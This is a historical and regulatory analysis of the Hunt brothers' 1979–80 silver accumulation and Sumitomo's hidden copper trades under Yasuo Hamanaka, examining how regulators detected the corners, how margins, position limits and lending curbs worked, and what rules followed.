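Herbert Hunt told a House subcommittee in May 1980 that he had bought silver because the American economy was weakening and inflation was rampant. "At no time did I attempt to corner, squeeze or manipulate the silver market," he said in the testimony, which was reprinted as *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*. He said he had generally finished buying futures before July 1979, when silver cost about $8.50 an ounce.

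The SEC's figures partly support Herbert, since the position doubled before the end of July. But it then grew by about 70 million ounces, and he was vice president of the company that made most of the purchases. His statement may be accurate for contracts in his own name, but it poorly describes the silver he helped to buy.

His statements to Comex in November 1979 are harder to defend. He told an exchange committee that he was not working with the Conti group, had no physical silver and did not intend to take delivery. The family had owned 37 million ounces of bullion at the start of that year. Even if all of it belonged to relatives or companies, his answer would have misled anyone trying to learn how much metal the Hunts controlled. From January 1980, the Hunts took delivery on maturing contracts.

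The evidence shows that the groups were in contact, but not that they agreed to work together. Waltuch met Bunker Hunt at a horse sale in Kentucky in July 1979, in Paris in September and in Zurich in October. Nahas was at the last two meetings. Waltuch said that Hunt was "picking my brain" about silver and that the size of the Hunts' holdings later surprised him. On March 26, 1980, Bunker announced a plan to issue bonds backed by silver, with Nahas and Fustok among his partners. The bond plan and Nahas's loan show that the groups were doing business together by early 1980, but do not prove that they had coordinated their buying the previous summer.

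Goldschmidt also said that silver never showed the backwardation that a corner can cause, since the nearest contract always cost less than the later ones, and that high prices led households to sell more silver. He was not neutral, because his firm had acted for some of the largest buyers, but his claim about prices is easy to check. He added that silver and gold peaked on the same day, during a period of high inflation and crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

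Senator Donald Stewart, who chaired the hearing, objected that Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan while silver had fallen to about $16. Waltuch replied that gold had risen since March, and that silver was lagging because buyers feared the Hunts would have to sell. His answer weakens his other claim, that nobody can move a market for long if the price is not justified. If fear of the Hunts selling could hold the price down, their buying had probably helped push it up.

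Influencing a price is different from manipulating it. *Testing for the cause of the price rise in silver* (Williams, 1995) explains why the difference was hard to establish in the lawsuit against the Hunts by Minpeco, a Peruvian mining company that had sold silver short. Most manipulation cases concern a sudden price rise in the last days or hours of one contract, when a single trader holds a large position and few other longs remain. A court can then ask whether that position caused the rise. The silver case involved many actions by many people over many months. The judge told the jury that Minpeco had to prove the defendants played a substantial part in the price rise. In Williams's view, Minpeco came close to treating the effect on the price as the manipulation itself.

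His objection is serious, because any purchase this large would affect the price, whatever the buyer wanted. The jury nevertheless found against the Hunts in 1988, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Bunker settled the CFTC's charges the following year without admitting or denying them. An innocent explanation is most plausible for the years before 1979, when the brothers were accumulating a metal they thought was too cheap, and less plausible for the second half of 1979, when they began to take large quantities of metal and Herbert gave Comex his misleading answers. Paul Volcker (1980), chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress that there was evidence of "an attempt to control the supply of a significant commodity".

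### Who knew

The CFTC had the earliest official view, through its daily position reports. It later gave Stewart a list of the accounts that held silver futures at Conti in the first half of 1979. The commissioners had probably discussed the Hunts by July 1979. At a House hearing on March 31, 1980, Representative Benjamin Rosenthal, who thought regulators had been too casual about the family, played part of a recording of the CFTC's July 27, 1979 meeting. The Christian Science Monitor's *The silver 'meltdown' that wasn't* mentioned the recording but did not report what the commissioners said on it. At the same hearing, CFTC chairman James Stone said that "cash hoarding" of silver had gone on for five years or longer.

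The exchanges learned about the main buyers in October. Comex set up a special committee on silver on October 3. On October 22 the committee met the Conti group and asked it to cut its December position by 500 contracts a week. The group agreed instead to roll its contracts into months after May 1980. In late October Herbert Hunt promised a Chicago Board of Trade committee that he would not take delivery in February if rolling forward was cheaper than paying to store and finance the metal. The Comex committee questioned him on November 6.

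Comex also worried about how other traders read the Conti group's activity. People on the trading floor said that silver went up whenever Waltuch walked in, since he often arrived with orders to buy. In November the exchange's president asked Goldschmidt to keep him away from the silver ring. Goldschmidt thought the request improper and refused, but he suggested that Waltuch make himself less conspicuous.

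Professional traders heard many rumours, some of them fairly accurate. Rumours put the Hunts' deal with Mocatta at about $500 million. The deal's 4,583 contracts were worth between $367 million and $458 million at late November prices of $16 to $20 an ounce. By January, Philipp Brothers had concluded that the Hunts were the only longs large enough to take its silver. But even a well-placed broker might not know how much silver the Hunts held. In February or March 1980, Goldschmidt had breakfast with Bunker Hunt in New York to see whether he wanted to buy more. Hunt said he had enough, but Goldschmidt testified that he had "no idea how much" that was.

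He also told the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry that he thought the CFTC could add up a trader's accounts across brokers but did not tell the brokers the total. He said Conti might have restricted Nahas and lost less money if it had known about his large position elsewhere. The confidentiality rule kept competitors from exploiting one another's positions, but it also left the firms that had guaranteed the Hunts' trades knowing less about the family's total futures position than the CFTC, which had no money at risk.

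Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker heard reports of unusual speculation in silver in autumn 1979 and asked other agencies about it, including those responsible for commodity markets, but learned little or nothing that was not already public. He testified that until March 26, 1980, he knew nothing about the size of the Hunts' positions beyond press rumours, and nothing about bank lending against silver. The Federal Reserve supervised many of the banks, but usually learned about individual loans only when it examined a bank's books afterwards. Around midday on March 26, a large brokerage called to say that the Hunts were failing to meet margin calls.

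The brokers' shareholders learned even later. The SEC found that before March 27, none of the six securities firms had disclosed the Hunt positions or the risk they posed. All six were public companies or the main subsidiaries of public companies. The New York Stock Exchange, which was supposed to monitor its member firms, had not collected enough information from them or checked what they told it.

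### Dating the detection

| | Silver, 1979–80 |
|---|---|
| Accumulation began | 1973 for the original holding; late July 1979 for IMIC's purchases |
| First credible warning | Probably July 27, 1979, at the CFTC; October 3 at the latest, when Comex formed its committee |
| A body able to act knew the size and the owner | By November 6, 1979 for the Hunts' own futures; January 23, 1980 with IMIC included; after March 26 for bullion and loans |
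| Effective action | January 21, 1980, when Comex restricted silver trading to closing existing positions |

If the buildup began with IMIC's first purchases and was detected when Comex questioned Herbert Hunt, the detection lag was about 15 weeks and the response lag about 11. But Comex could see only part of the position in November. No authority had combined the figures for futures, bullion and loans before the restriction of January 21. When Volcker and the other regulators began urgently collecting those figures in late March, precise and complete data were still hard to obtain.

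Some of the position was hard to see. The CFTC received no routine reports on bullion or on forward contracts in London and Zurich, and Swiss secrecy protected the clients of foreign banks. Staff could make a special call for information on the rest, but only once they became suspicious.

The warning signs that reached American officials in 1979 were strong enough to justify an inquiry. The CFTC had position reports and had recently seen the Hunts spread a position among relatives. Comex knew by October that the Conti group was large enough to negotiate with, and Herbert Hunt appeared before it two weeks later. Brokers had the loan records, and the Federal Reserve was asking questions. A shared list of accounts, lenders and known connections would have revealed much of the position months before the collapse, although not the identities of the Swiss bank's clients.

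Even with such a list, officials would have had to decide how much silver was too much. Silver futures had no legal limit on positions like the one for soybeans, and Berkovitz notes that the exchanges were reluctant to restrict speculation in them. Goldschmidt said that most people in the business had thought the silver market too big to need limits. At the end of 1979, the Hunts and IMIC held only about 9 per cent of all open silver contracts on the two main exchanges, but those contracts equalled 76 per cent of the certified stocks available for delivery in the exchanges' warehouses. Looking back, Goldschmidt thought September would have been the time to impose a limit. Comex did not adopt one until January 7, 1980, when silver was trading at almost $40 an ounce.

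## What ended the silver accumulation and what rules followed, 1979–92

Comex had been raising margins for almost four months when it limited silver positions on January 7, 1980. The Hunts had kept acquiring silver throughout those months, and they continued after the new limit.

### Why higher margins did not stop the buying

Comex raised its minimum deposit on silver futures six times between August 1979 and March 1980, and the Chicago Board of Trade raised its own seven times, according to the House Committee on Agriculture's report *Futures Trading Act of 1982* (1982). A higher deposit normally discourages buying because each contract ties up more of the buyer's cash.

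The Hunts had plenty of cash while the price was rising. In September Comex set the deposit for most delivery months at $20,000 a contract. By early February it was $60,000 for positions as large as the Hunts' at certain brokers. On a 5,000-ounce contract, the extra $40,000 was $8 an ounce. Silver cost no more than about $18 an ounce in September and at least $31 in early February, so anyone who held a long contract throughout gained at least $13 an ounce, more than enough to cover the larger deposit.

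Shorts had to post the larger deposit while also covering their daily losses. The committee noted that short speculators who bought back their contracts to avoid these payments would push the price up further. By January most small traders had left the market. A margin increase in a rising market can therefore hurt the shorts more than the long whose buying is driving the price.

A broker acting alone achieved even less. In September 1979 the brokerage Shearson raised its margin requirement on the Hunt accounts to $20,000 a contract, and the family's accounts there moved to Bache, according to Judge Lasker in *Minpeco, SA v. Hunt* (1988).

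### A limit in Chicago, then one in New York

On October 25, 1979, the Chicago Board of Trade capped a speculator's silver position at 600 contracts, or 3 million ounces. Unlike a margin increase, a cap restrains rich traders as much as poor ones. Comex preferred to negotiate with traders who held large long positions, a practice known as "jawboning". On January 7, 1980, it imposed limits of 500 contracts in the nearest delivery month and 2,000 in all months combined.

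The ten weeks between the two limits are a rough test of what the Chicago limit achieved. Silver rose from about $18 at the end of September to $34.45 at the end of December, so the limit clearly did not stop the rise. The Hunts could still buy in New York, where three of the brothers added 675 Comex contracts through one broker, E.F. Hutton, in November and December, according to the SEC. The limit had not yet removed their Chicago position either. In mid-January the Hunts still had 1,500 contracts there for February delivery to pass on to a metals dealer.

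The comparison cannot show what would have happened if both exchanges had acted in October, because traders could buy silver in one city and sell it in the other, so Chicago's price would have followed New York's whatever Chicago's rules were. In a June 1985 report, CFTC staff concluded that Comex should probably have stopped negotiating sooner, as Chicago had. The voluntary agreements had little effect on positions until late, and the staff thought the agreements might have made Comex less credible when it enforced its limits.

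Berkovitz reports that by the end of December the Hunts and the Conti group owned more than half of the deliverable silver in Comex's depositories. They also held March contracts equal to 122 per cent of all the silver there. If the two groups had acted together and demanded delivery, the shorts would have owed more silver than the depositories held, and less than half of that stock belonged to anyone else. This would fit Pirrong's definition of a corner, at least until more silver could reach the depositories.

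Silver kept rising at first despite Comex's limit, from almost $40 on January 7 to above $50 on January 17. Between those dates, the Hunts negotiated their deal with Philipp Brothers, giving up 5,698 futures contracts and buying the same amount of silver as bullion. Their total claim on silver barely changed, but it became far more expensive to finance. The contracts had required deposits of $30,000 each, or about $171 million in total. The bullion cost $1.04 billion, payable in six instalments, with the largest, $434 million, due on March 31.

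Philipp Brothers had approached the Hunts, so the limit may not have caused the deal. But anyone who moved from futures into metal had to pay the full price instead of a small deposit. The Hunts had also withdrawn and used the gains on their futures, so they had to raise that money again when they took delivery. They therefore depended more on lenders as they converted more futures into silver.

### Closing trades only

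On January 21 Comex banned new speculative positions in silver. Traders could still close existing contracts, and hedgers could still trade. The next day Chicago adopted a similar rule for the January, February and March contracts. It also ordered traders to cut their February positions by a quarter in each of the next four weeks.

Under such a rule, a long who wants to sell can find few buyers except shorts who are closing their own positions. On January 22 silver fell by about $10 to $34. The timing suggests that the rule had a large effect, but the price had already dropped from above $50 on January 17 to about $44. High prices had also reduced industrial demand and led people who had been holding silver to sell it. The House Committee on Agriculture judged the short-term effect of most of the exchanges' measures unclear. It was more confident that, over time, the measures made it hard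 for the large longs to acquire more silver through futures.

Under the rule, the Hunts could still keep their bullion and take delivery on contracts they already held. Silver stayed between $31 and $38.50 for the next six weeks, while they continued to take delivery and pay for metal. A representative who approached Barclays for a loan in March said the Hunts had begun to look to Europe as the American exchanges tightened their restrictions. The ban therefore ended the buildup in American futures, but the Hunts could keep acquiring silver as long as they could borrow.

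### When the loans ran out

On October 6, 1979, the Federal Reserve asked banks not to lend for speculation. At first the request hardly affected the Hunts, whose silver debts rose by about $896 million between January 17 and March 27, 1980. But banks began to refuse them more often. Morgan Guaranty turned down a request for $100 million in February, Barclays and Deutsche Bank refused loans in early March, and three Canadian banks each refused $100 million on March 18, though one later agreed to lend $75 million.

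Barclays, Deutsche Bank and the Canadian banks cited the Federal Reserve's request. Barclays also feared that London would restrict silver speculation, and said it could not assess the Hunts' finances at short notice. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve and several of the Hunts' lenders said the loans had not breached the request, because the money maintained existing positions and did not pay for new ones. The request may have restrained lending partly because some bankers thought it was stricter than it was.

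As the price fell, the Hunts went from receiving daily payments to paying their brokers for each day's losses, and lenders wanted more silver as security. On March 13 their Bermuda company, IMIC, told Merrill Lynch that it could not meet a margin call of about $45 million on time. Four days later the family told Bache that it lacked the cash for a $44 million call. Both firms accepted silver instead. On March 25 and 26 the Hunts stopped paying their brokers altogether, and on March 27 silver fell to $10.80.

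The brokers still had to pay the exchanges' clearing organisations. Bache held about 4,500 Hunt contracts, so it had to pay $22.5 million for each day that silver fell by $1 an ounce. At the end of February its capital had exceeded the legal minimum by only about $38 million, less than two such payments.

Another exchange rule made the brokers' losses look smaller. Comex limited how far most futures prices could fall in a day, but the price for immediate delivery could fall freely. By March 27 the gap between the two averaged more than $13 an ounce. Brokers normally valued accounts at the futures prices, even though nobody would buy at those prices. On March 28 IMIC's account at Merrill showed a surplus of $64 million by that method, but a deficit of more than $80 million at the price for immediate delivery.

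Comex, which had earlier raised silver margins, cut them by a third on March 26 at Bache's request, freeing about $80 million for the firm. SEC staff objected that exchanges could change margins to help particular firms and so weaken the capital rules meant to protect the public. Bache also asked Comex not to open the silver market on March 27, but Comex opened it. Reed Dunn, a CFTC commissioner, said he would consider closing it only in a "national emergency". According to a Merrill executive, Dunn did not think the collapse of a firm as large as Bache would qualify.

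Engelhard, the parent of Philipp Brothers, expected to have to sue the Hunts when the $434 million instalment fell due, and feared that a suit would bankrupt them and force the sale of their silver. After banks refused to refinance the debt on the night of March 30, Engelhard accepted Canadian oil interests instead and kept the silver the Hunts had pledged. A group of banks later arranged a $1.1 billion loan through Placid Oil, which Hunt family trusts owned, and the Hunts used it to repay their brokers and other creditors.

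Volcker told the banks that the Federal Reserve would not object to the loan if the borrowers agreed not to buy silver or other commodities for speculation while it lasted. This condition covered purchases that position limits did not restrict, including bullion, but the regulators obtained it only because the Hunts needed a rescue. In early April the family still owned about 150 million ounces of silver, although its futures holdings had fallen from 24,722 contracts in September to 1,444.

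Every clearing member met its obligations, and Goldschmidt, ContiCommodity's chairman, thought this showed that the system had worked. But a margin cut had helped Bache meet its obligations. The Hunt brothers lost more than $1 billion.

### Did Comex's governors act to save themselves?

Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges for the collapse. He told Congress in May 1980 that higher margins had shut out small buyers while position limits forced large traders to sell, leaving him "a seller without buyers". He suggested that some members of Comex's board had held short positions and had changed the rules to push the price down. Reason's *The Silver Trading Caper* noted that the closing-trades rule did let short sellers get out at lower prices. The rule also relieved metals dealers, whose banks had become reluctant to finance their margin calls.

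The House Committee on Agriculture investigated the silver positions of Comex's governors. On the days when Comex imposed its limits and its ban on new positions, most of the governors with reportable silver futures were net short. But they reported the largest short positions as hedges, and when the committee included their physical silver, the governors as a group were net long for most of the period. If the price had fallen, they would have lost about as much on their metal as they gained on their futures, or more.

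This answers the charge that they stood to profit from a collapse, but it does not remove their interest in one. The committee acknowledged that lower prices may have relieved governors with hedged silver of heavy interest costs and drains on their cash. It concluded that the available information did not prove any motive other than keeping the market orderly. It also noted that the CFTC had been pressing the board to act.

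The case of Raymond Nessim, a governor who worked for Philipp Brothers, shows how hard it was to infer a governor's motive from his firm's position. He voted for the limits on January 7, and four days later his firm began negotiating its silver sale to the Hunts. By January 21, when he voted to ban new positions, the deal had covered almost half of the firm's short position. A lower price would still have eased the margin calls on the rest, but the Hunts now owed the firm about $880 million, and a price collapse would make them less able to pay.

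Short sellers accused the same board of favouring the Hunts. Minpeco, a Peruvian company that had sold silver short, argued that conflicts of interest among 13 of the 24 governors kept Comex talking when it should have acted. Charles Mattey, a governor from Bache, earned most of his income from commissions on trades by customers related to the Hunts, but he proposed one of the September margin increases and voted for the January limits. No governor voted against those limits or the ban, though five abstained on the ban.

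Lasker dismissed the claims against Comex. The law allowed him to hold an exchange liable only if self-interest or another improper motive was the "sole or dominant" reason for its conduct, so the ruling leaves open the possibility that private interests influenced some of the governors. On the evidence, the Hunts' accusation is unproven, and Comex had a good public reason to act against positions of that size. But a board of traders was bound to face such accusations however it voted. The House committee thought that even the appearance of a conflict of interest greatly damaged the industry, and asked the CFTC and the exchanges to work together on the problem.

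### Compulsory limits and shared information

In April 1980 the CFTC approved the silver limits that the exchanges had adopted as emergency measures. It then required exchanges to set limits for every futures contract that had no federal limit. Critics objected that the agency had not shown that limits worked and was generalizing from silver to markets with abundant deliverable supplies. The CFTC answered that any market can absorb only so much buying or selling by one large trader. Congress endorsed the policy in 1982.

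Setting limits in advance would also answer one of Goldschmidt's objections to the silver measures. He had told the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry that a retroactive limit was equivalent to forced liquidation, because a trader already above it has to sell. A trader who starts buying after the limit is set knows where he must stop.

The CFTC also changed its financial rules for brokers. It restricted borrowing against physical commodities to pay the margin on long futures, which the Hunts had done with silver. It also cut the time an account could remain in deficit before it reduced the broker's capital, from two business days to one. SEC staff wanted a limit on how much any securities firm could risk on one customer or related group. They reasoned that if such a limit worked, firms would not need stricter rules on investigating their customers' finances. A broker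 could then protect itself without knowing how much silver its customer held elsewhere.

Cooperation between agencies improved less clearly. The House committee found that communication had been informal and too slow, and that agency heads had met only when the market was collapsing. A 1980 law ordered the CFTC, the SEC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to examine the episode together, and they reported in June 1981. The committee's 1982 bill would also let the CFTC share information with securities exchanges and other self-regulating bodies, which could disclose it only in their own disciplinary or regulatory proceedings.

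Foreign accounts remained hard to monitor. During the buildup, foreign traders in metals had been exempt from filing one of the standard forms for new positions, which made it harder to tell how large the Conti group was and how its members were related. The CFTC warned that foreign accounts would be involved if anything similar happened again. The committee replied that the CFTC already had the authority to demand reports from large foreign traders and should use it. The committee also asked for better computers because it considered the CFTC's surveillance system out of date.

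### From limits to accountability

In 1984 the CFTC let Comex triple its silver position limits, to 1,500 contracts in the delivery month and 6,000 overall. In 1992 it allowed exchanges to replace limits on some contracts with accountability levels, first for financial futures and then for metals and energy. A trader who exceeds an accountability level may keep the position but must explain its size, purpose and any hedging if the exchange asks. For metals, the exchange must also have the power to order the trader to stop adding to the position.

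Comex set the accountability level for silver at 7,500 contracts and kept the fixed limit of 1,500 in the delivery month. Berkovitz explains that the CFTC accepted accountability levels for metals because some of these markets had become as active as the financial markets it was already exempting. The decision partly revived an idea from the agency's 1976 advisory committee, which had wanted surveillance instead of limits.

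The Hunts would have passed 7,500 contracts by September 1979 at the latest, if Comex counted IMIC's contracts with theirs. An explanation alone might not have helped, since Herbert Hunt gave Comex misleading answers when it questioned him that November. The power to order a trader to stop is more useful, because the exchange can use it without believing his answer or proving that he is lying. It also avoids the forced sales that Goldschmidt feared. But it applies only to futures, so the Hunts could still have bought bullion.

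### Nine years to a penalty

The CFTC began investigating in March 1980 and filed its complaint against the two brothers and four associates in February 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. Minpeco had sued in 1981, and its case reached a verdict first. In August 1988, after a six-month trial, a jury found that the Hunts had conspired with others to corner the market. It awarded $63 million in damages, which antitrust law tripled to $189 million. Earlier settlements reduced the judgment to $134 million, according to Time's *Big Bill for a Bullion Binge*.

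Minpeco could not prove who had controlled every account. The defendants argued that its analysis of 48 accounts included 17 that nobody had linked to the conspiracy. In a 1989 ruling, *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*, Judge Lasker agreed that the evidence was too weak for some of the 17. Two of those belonged to men named Huddleston, whose trades had merely resembled the conspirators'. Lasker still upheld the verdict because the disputed accounts made up only a small part of the silver that the defendants were said to have controlled.

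Bunker Hunt settled with the CFTC in December 1989, agreeing to a penalty and a trading ban. By then, almost ten years after the peak, silver cost $5.64 an ounce.

Delay makes a penalty less of a deterrent. At 10 per cent annual interest, a payment of $134 million in August 1988 was worth only about $59 million in January 1980. The brothers' trading losses were far larger and came within weeks. But a cornerer who sold his holdings in time would have avoided such losses, and the main threat left would have been a court judgment, which he could try to delay. The Hunts' lawyers tried to wear Minpeco down through delay. *The Hunt Family Silver Venture* attributes the strategy's failure partly to the CFTC's charges and also to a tax dispute and the 1986 fall in oil prices, which reduced the family's wealth.

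## Sumitomo's hidden copper trades and the missed warnings, 1985–98

The Hunts at least knew how much silver they owned, but the Japanese trading company Sumitomo Corporation said it had not known about the copper contracts in its own name. For about eleven years, its trader Yasuo Hamanaka kept much of his copper trading out of the company's books. By late 1995, he and an American merchant controlled almost all the copper in the warehouses of the London Metal Exchange (LME), whose prices were the benchmark for copper worldwide.

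### Trades in a notebook

Sumitomo sold copper to cable makers and rod mills, mainly in Asia, and used futures to protect itself against price changes. Hamanaka became head of its copper team in August 1987. *Rogue copper trader draws eight year prison term* (The Japan Times, 1998) reports the Tokyo District Court's finding that he had by then been hiding trades for two years. He had started in 1985 with Saburo Shimizu, then the team's head, and the hidden losses had reached 6.5 billion yen when Shimizu left in 1987. By June 1996 they were 285 billion yen, or $2.6 billion.

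According to the CFTC's 1998 settlement order, the team had lost money on ordinary purchases and sales of copper, and the two men speculated in futures to win it back. Hamanaka left the speculative trades out of Sumitomo's bookkeeping system and recorded them in personal notebooks.

This works only if nobody else in the company sees the paperwork. The Los Angeles Times' *Copper Markets Brace for an Uncertain Week* reported that Sumitomo's president, Tomiichi Akiyama, told a Japanese newspaper that bank papers meant for the finance department had gone straight to Hamanaka. Akiyama put the hidden trades at $20 billion a year, about twice the copper business in the official records. He also blamed the company for leaving one man in charge of a section for too long, and promised to rotate section heads more often.

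Hamanaka needed cash to cover his growing losses. Sumitomo said that he faked trades in October and November 1994 to raise money, and Tokyo prosecutors charged him with defrauding its Hong Kong office of more than $770 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Copper Trader Charged With Fraud* (1996). The Wall Street Journal reported in July 1996 that banks had also lent Sumitomo money in the form of derivative contracts, with $500 million from Chase and $400 million from J.P. Morgan. CNNfn's *Morgan cited on Sumitomo* (1997) explains that this form let Hamanaka record Morgan's loan as copper trades. Copper buyers later sued Morgan, accusing it of joining in the manipulation. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Copper Antitrust Litigation* (2006) let their claims go forward without deciding whether they were true.

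A London custom could also hide a loss. *Commodities*, an article by Spink in the magazine Euromoney, describes how brokers let clients renew contracts at "historical prices". If a trader has bought copper at $2,500 a tonne and the price is $2,000 when the contract falls due, he should pay the $500 difference. If his broker renews the contract at $2,500, the loss moves into the new contract and he pays nothing yet. It is unclear how far Hamanaka relied on this. David King, the LME's chief executive, reviewed the custom in November 1995 and kept it, on condition that senior management at both firms approved each case. He feared that a ban would only move it off the exchange.

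### Buying copper that never arrived

Starting in late 1993, Hamanaka signed a series of supply contracts with a newly formed New York copper merchant, which the Seventh Circuit's *Loeb Industries v. Sumitomo Corporation* (2002) identifies as Global Minerals and Metals. Global was not a party to the CFTC's settlements with Sumitomo and, later, Merrill Lynch, so the findings in those settlements do not bind it.

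The seven contracts obliged Sumitomo to buy 1,194,000 tonnes of copper between 1994 and 1997, including 30,000 tonnes a month from 1995. It would pay the LME price at the time of shipment or a minimum price, whichever was higher. In return, the merchant would give Sumitomo 30 per cent of any amount by which the market price exceeded the minimum. If the minimum was $2,000 a tonne and the market price $2,800, Sumitomo would pay $2,800 and get $240 back. A firm that resells copper at the market price has little reason to care what that price is, but the 30 per cent share gave Sumitomo a reason to want it high.

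The contracts also gave Hamanaka a way to explain why he was buying so many futures. A firm that must buy 30,000 tonnes a month at the market price may well want to hedge. The LME had no position limits, so he did not need a hedge exemption, but he did need an explanation that would satisfy brokers and officials. Sumitomo, however, immediately resold half of the copper for 1995 and 1996, roughly 360,000 tonnes, to the merchant's own supplier, and never took delivery of it. Checking the shipments would have exposed his story as false, even though the contracts supported it.

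Hamanaka and the merchant did much of their joint trading through "B" accounts, as they called them, at several brokers. These accounts let the merchant's staff trade LME futures in Sumitomo's name and on its credit. Hamanaka gave the staff power of attorney using documents with his superiors' forged signatures. The Tokyo court found that he forged signatures on four documents between September 1993 and September 1994. In the United States, Sumitomo would have faced a question on the CFTC's Form 40 about which outsiders controlled its trading, but the trading in these accounts took place in London.

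### Cornering the warehouses

The most detailed figures come from the CFTC's *In the Matter of Global Minerals & Metals Corp*, a 1999 order that settled charges against two subsidiaries of the brokerage Merrill Lynch. At the end of September 1995, the "B" account at Merrill held contracts for about 780,000 tonnes. With Sumitomo's other accounts, the total was nearly 2 million tonnes, and the group also controlled about half of the copper in LME warehouses.

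Selling a position that large would have pushed the price down, so in September the group agreed to raise the price first by taking delivery on some of the contracts and keeping the copper off the market. LME futures fall due on every business day for the next three months, so the group could collect copper daily. It told brokers that it needed metal for the supply contracts and would "sift" the warrants it received for the best grades and locations.

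On November 24, 1995, Sumitomo controlled 8,098 of the 8,666 copper warrants in LME warehouses, or 93 per cent, through its accounts at Merrill. Each LME contract is for 25 tonnes, so everyone else had only about 14,000 tonnes in total. Including its holdings at other brokers, the group at times owned up to 100 per cent of the stocks.

The price for immediate delivery rose to more than $300 a tonne above the three-month price. The group could profit from this backwardation by selling copper outright or by "lending" it, which on the LME means selling for a near date and buying back for a later one. At a difference of $300, a holder who lent a tonne for three months earned $300 and got the copper back. Shorts who needed copper for immediate delivery had almost nowhere else to get it. According to the CFTC's findings, which Sumitomo neither admitted nor denied, this was a corner.

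Those high London prices also drew copper from Comex's warehouses, mostly in Arizona, to the LME's warehouse in Long Beach, California, where the group bought it. The CFTC later imposed a $125 million penalty on Sumitomo to approximate its gain from the scheme, which was less than 5 per cent of the $2.6 billion the company lost in the whole affair.

### What Merrill's staff knew

Merrill financed much of the copper, providing more than half a billion dollars. Each day it bought the contracts falling due, paid the clearing house for the warrants and sold them back to the "B" account for delivery the next day, charging 70 cents a tonne. While it owned the warrants overnight, Merrill lent some to other traders at the raised prices and kept the profit.

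The CFTC found that responsible staff at Merrill knew by November 6 that the group owned more than 70 per cent of the LME's copper. The staff also correctly concluded that the group had no genuine commercial need for the deliveries. Merrill had approved a separate $100 million credit line to pay for the copper the group picked out for shipment, but the group never used it. Merrill also saw no sign that the group was picking out copper or delivering it to customers. The group was withholding most of its copper and placing orders at steadily higher prices.

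Merrill's staff therefore knew how large the position was and who owned it, and had good evidence of its purpose, while the corner was still growing. But their firm was earning money from it, and they kept financing the deliveries. When the CFTC filed its charges in May 1999, Merrill called them "without merit". It settled six weeks later for $15 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and said it wanted to avoid "the expense and distraction of protracted litigation", CNNfn (1999) reported.

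### Four years of warnings, 1991–95

Officials in London first received documentary evidence in 1991. David Threlkeld, who ran a metals business there, sent King papers in which Hamanaka had asked Threlkeld to confirm several large copper trades that had never taken place. Treasury Today's *The rise and fall of Mr Copper*, relying on a Business Week article, describes one fake trade worth $425 million. King told the LME's members and the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), then Britain's chief financial regulator, about the papers.

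Rodgers (1996) recounts in *SIB carpeted trader five years ago* that Hamanaka and a colleague came to the SIB to explain. King, who was at the meeting, would not repeat what they said, but Rodgers reports a belief that they needed the papers for the Japanese tax authorities. A Sumitomo director told the press that those authorities were satisfied. According to The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*, the LME also asked Sumitomo to investigate, and the company found nothing.

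Threlkeld's papers were evidence of a false record, not of a large position, and neither the LME nor the SIB had authority over Sumitomo's internal affairs. But if Hamanaka told them the tax story, it was odd to find it reassuring, because it meant that a trader wanted confirmations of trades that did not exist. Sumitomo's own inquiry also had limited value if it relied on records that Hamanaka controlled. A better test would have been for Sumitomo to ask every broker to send a statement to its finance department.

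A year later another trader took a similar story to the Securities and Futures Authority (SFA), which regulated brokers in London. The SFA later investigated Winchester Commodities, a firm that dealt with Hamanaka, because of losses at the Chilean copper company Codelco. It cleared Winchester early in 1996.

The LME also worried about the size of Sumitomo's trading, which it raised with the company in 1991 and 1993, and it began requiring reports of large positions. Its chairman, Raj Bagri, said Sumitomo had assured the exchange that it was "fully aware of the level of trading", as The Independent's *Traders slate tarnished SIB copper inquiry* reported. Sumitomo could have said this honestly based on its official books, which contained only about a third of Hamanaka's trading if Akiyama's figures are right.

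The new reports came from LME members. Hamanaka did most of his London business through non-member brokers, who passed his orders to member firms. This made it hard to tell whose positions the member firms were carrying. Bagri said the exchange had asked the SFA several years earlier for more information about such brokers.

In 1993 an artificial backwardation squeezed the copper market, and Hamanaka was rumoured to be responsible. The LME fined a member, Credit Lyonnais Rouse, £100,000 after the firm admitted impropriety. It could not discipline Sumitomo because Sumitomo was not a member.

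Rumours about Hamanaka persisted. Traders called him "Mr Five Per Cent", after the share of the world copper market they thought he controlled. But he was a senior trader at the world's largest copper dealer, so enormous purchases were part of his job. Some traders bet against him by selling short, and lost because he could keep adding money longer than they could.

By late 1995 the price pattern was a warning sign too. Copper for immediate delivery cost more than copper for later delivery, a pattern called backwardation. This normally encourages owners to sell straight away, yet LME stocks remained high. Some traders suspected a hoard. Hamanaka said Sumitomo needed the metal in case its supplies failed. When officials asked about the stocks in Long Beach, the company said they were for immediate orders.

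### The inquiry that reached Sumitomo

In November 1995 the LME began looking into the backwardation. Because Sumitomo was outside its jurisdiction, it turned to the SIB, which could demand evidence from brokers' clients. The CFTC opened its own investigation of Sumitomo's trading around the same time. *Remarks of John E. Tull, Jr., Acting Chairman* (Tull, 1996) describes a joint effort with the SIB that began because of "unusual market conditions and volatility". This time the regulators had market-wide evidence, which they could pursue without first proving that one trader had falsified a document.

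CFTC staff reportedly interviewed Hamanaka in April 1996. On May 8 Sumitomo moved him out of his job because it suspected he had let an outsider trade in its name, and the copper price began to fall. The company then found a bank account in its name that it had not known about. Documents about his deals went by mistake to the finance department instead of to him. He confessed on June 5.

Lloyd Parry and Cope (1996), in *How a UK inspector halted the progress of the maverick trader*, credit the SIB with a coup. The SIB deserves much of the credit, because its inquiry put pressure on Sumitomo after four years of complaints had not. But on June 13, hours before Sumitomo announced a $1.8 billion loss, King was still saying that the LME did not believe anyone was manipulating the market. The CFTC learned of the hidden losses from the company that same day.

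| | Sumitomo | London Metal Exchange | CFTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation began | 1985 for the hidden trades; spring 1994 for the "B" account at Merrill | Spring 1994 at the latest | Spring 1994 at the latest |
| First credible warning | 1991, the questions about Threlkeld's papers | 1991, Threlkeld's papers | 1995, unusual copper prices |
| Knew the size and the owner | June 5, 1996, when Hamanaka confessed | Between November 1995 and June 1996 | Between November 1995 and June 13, 1996 |
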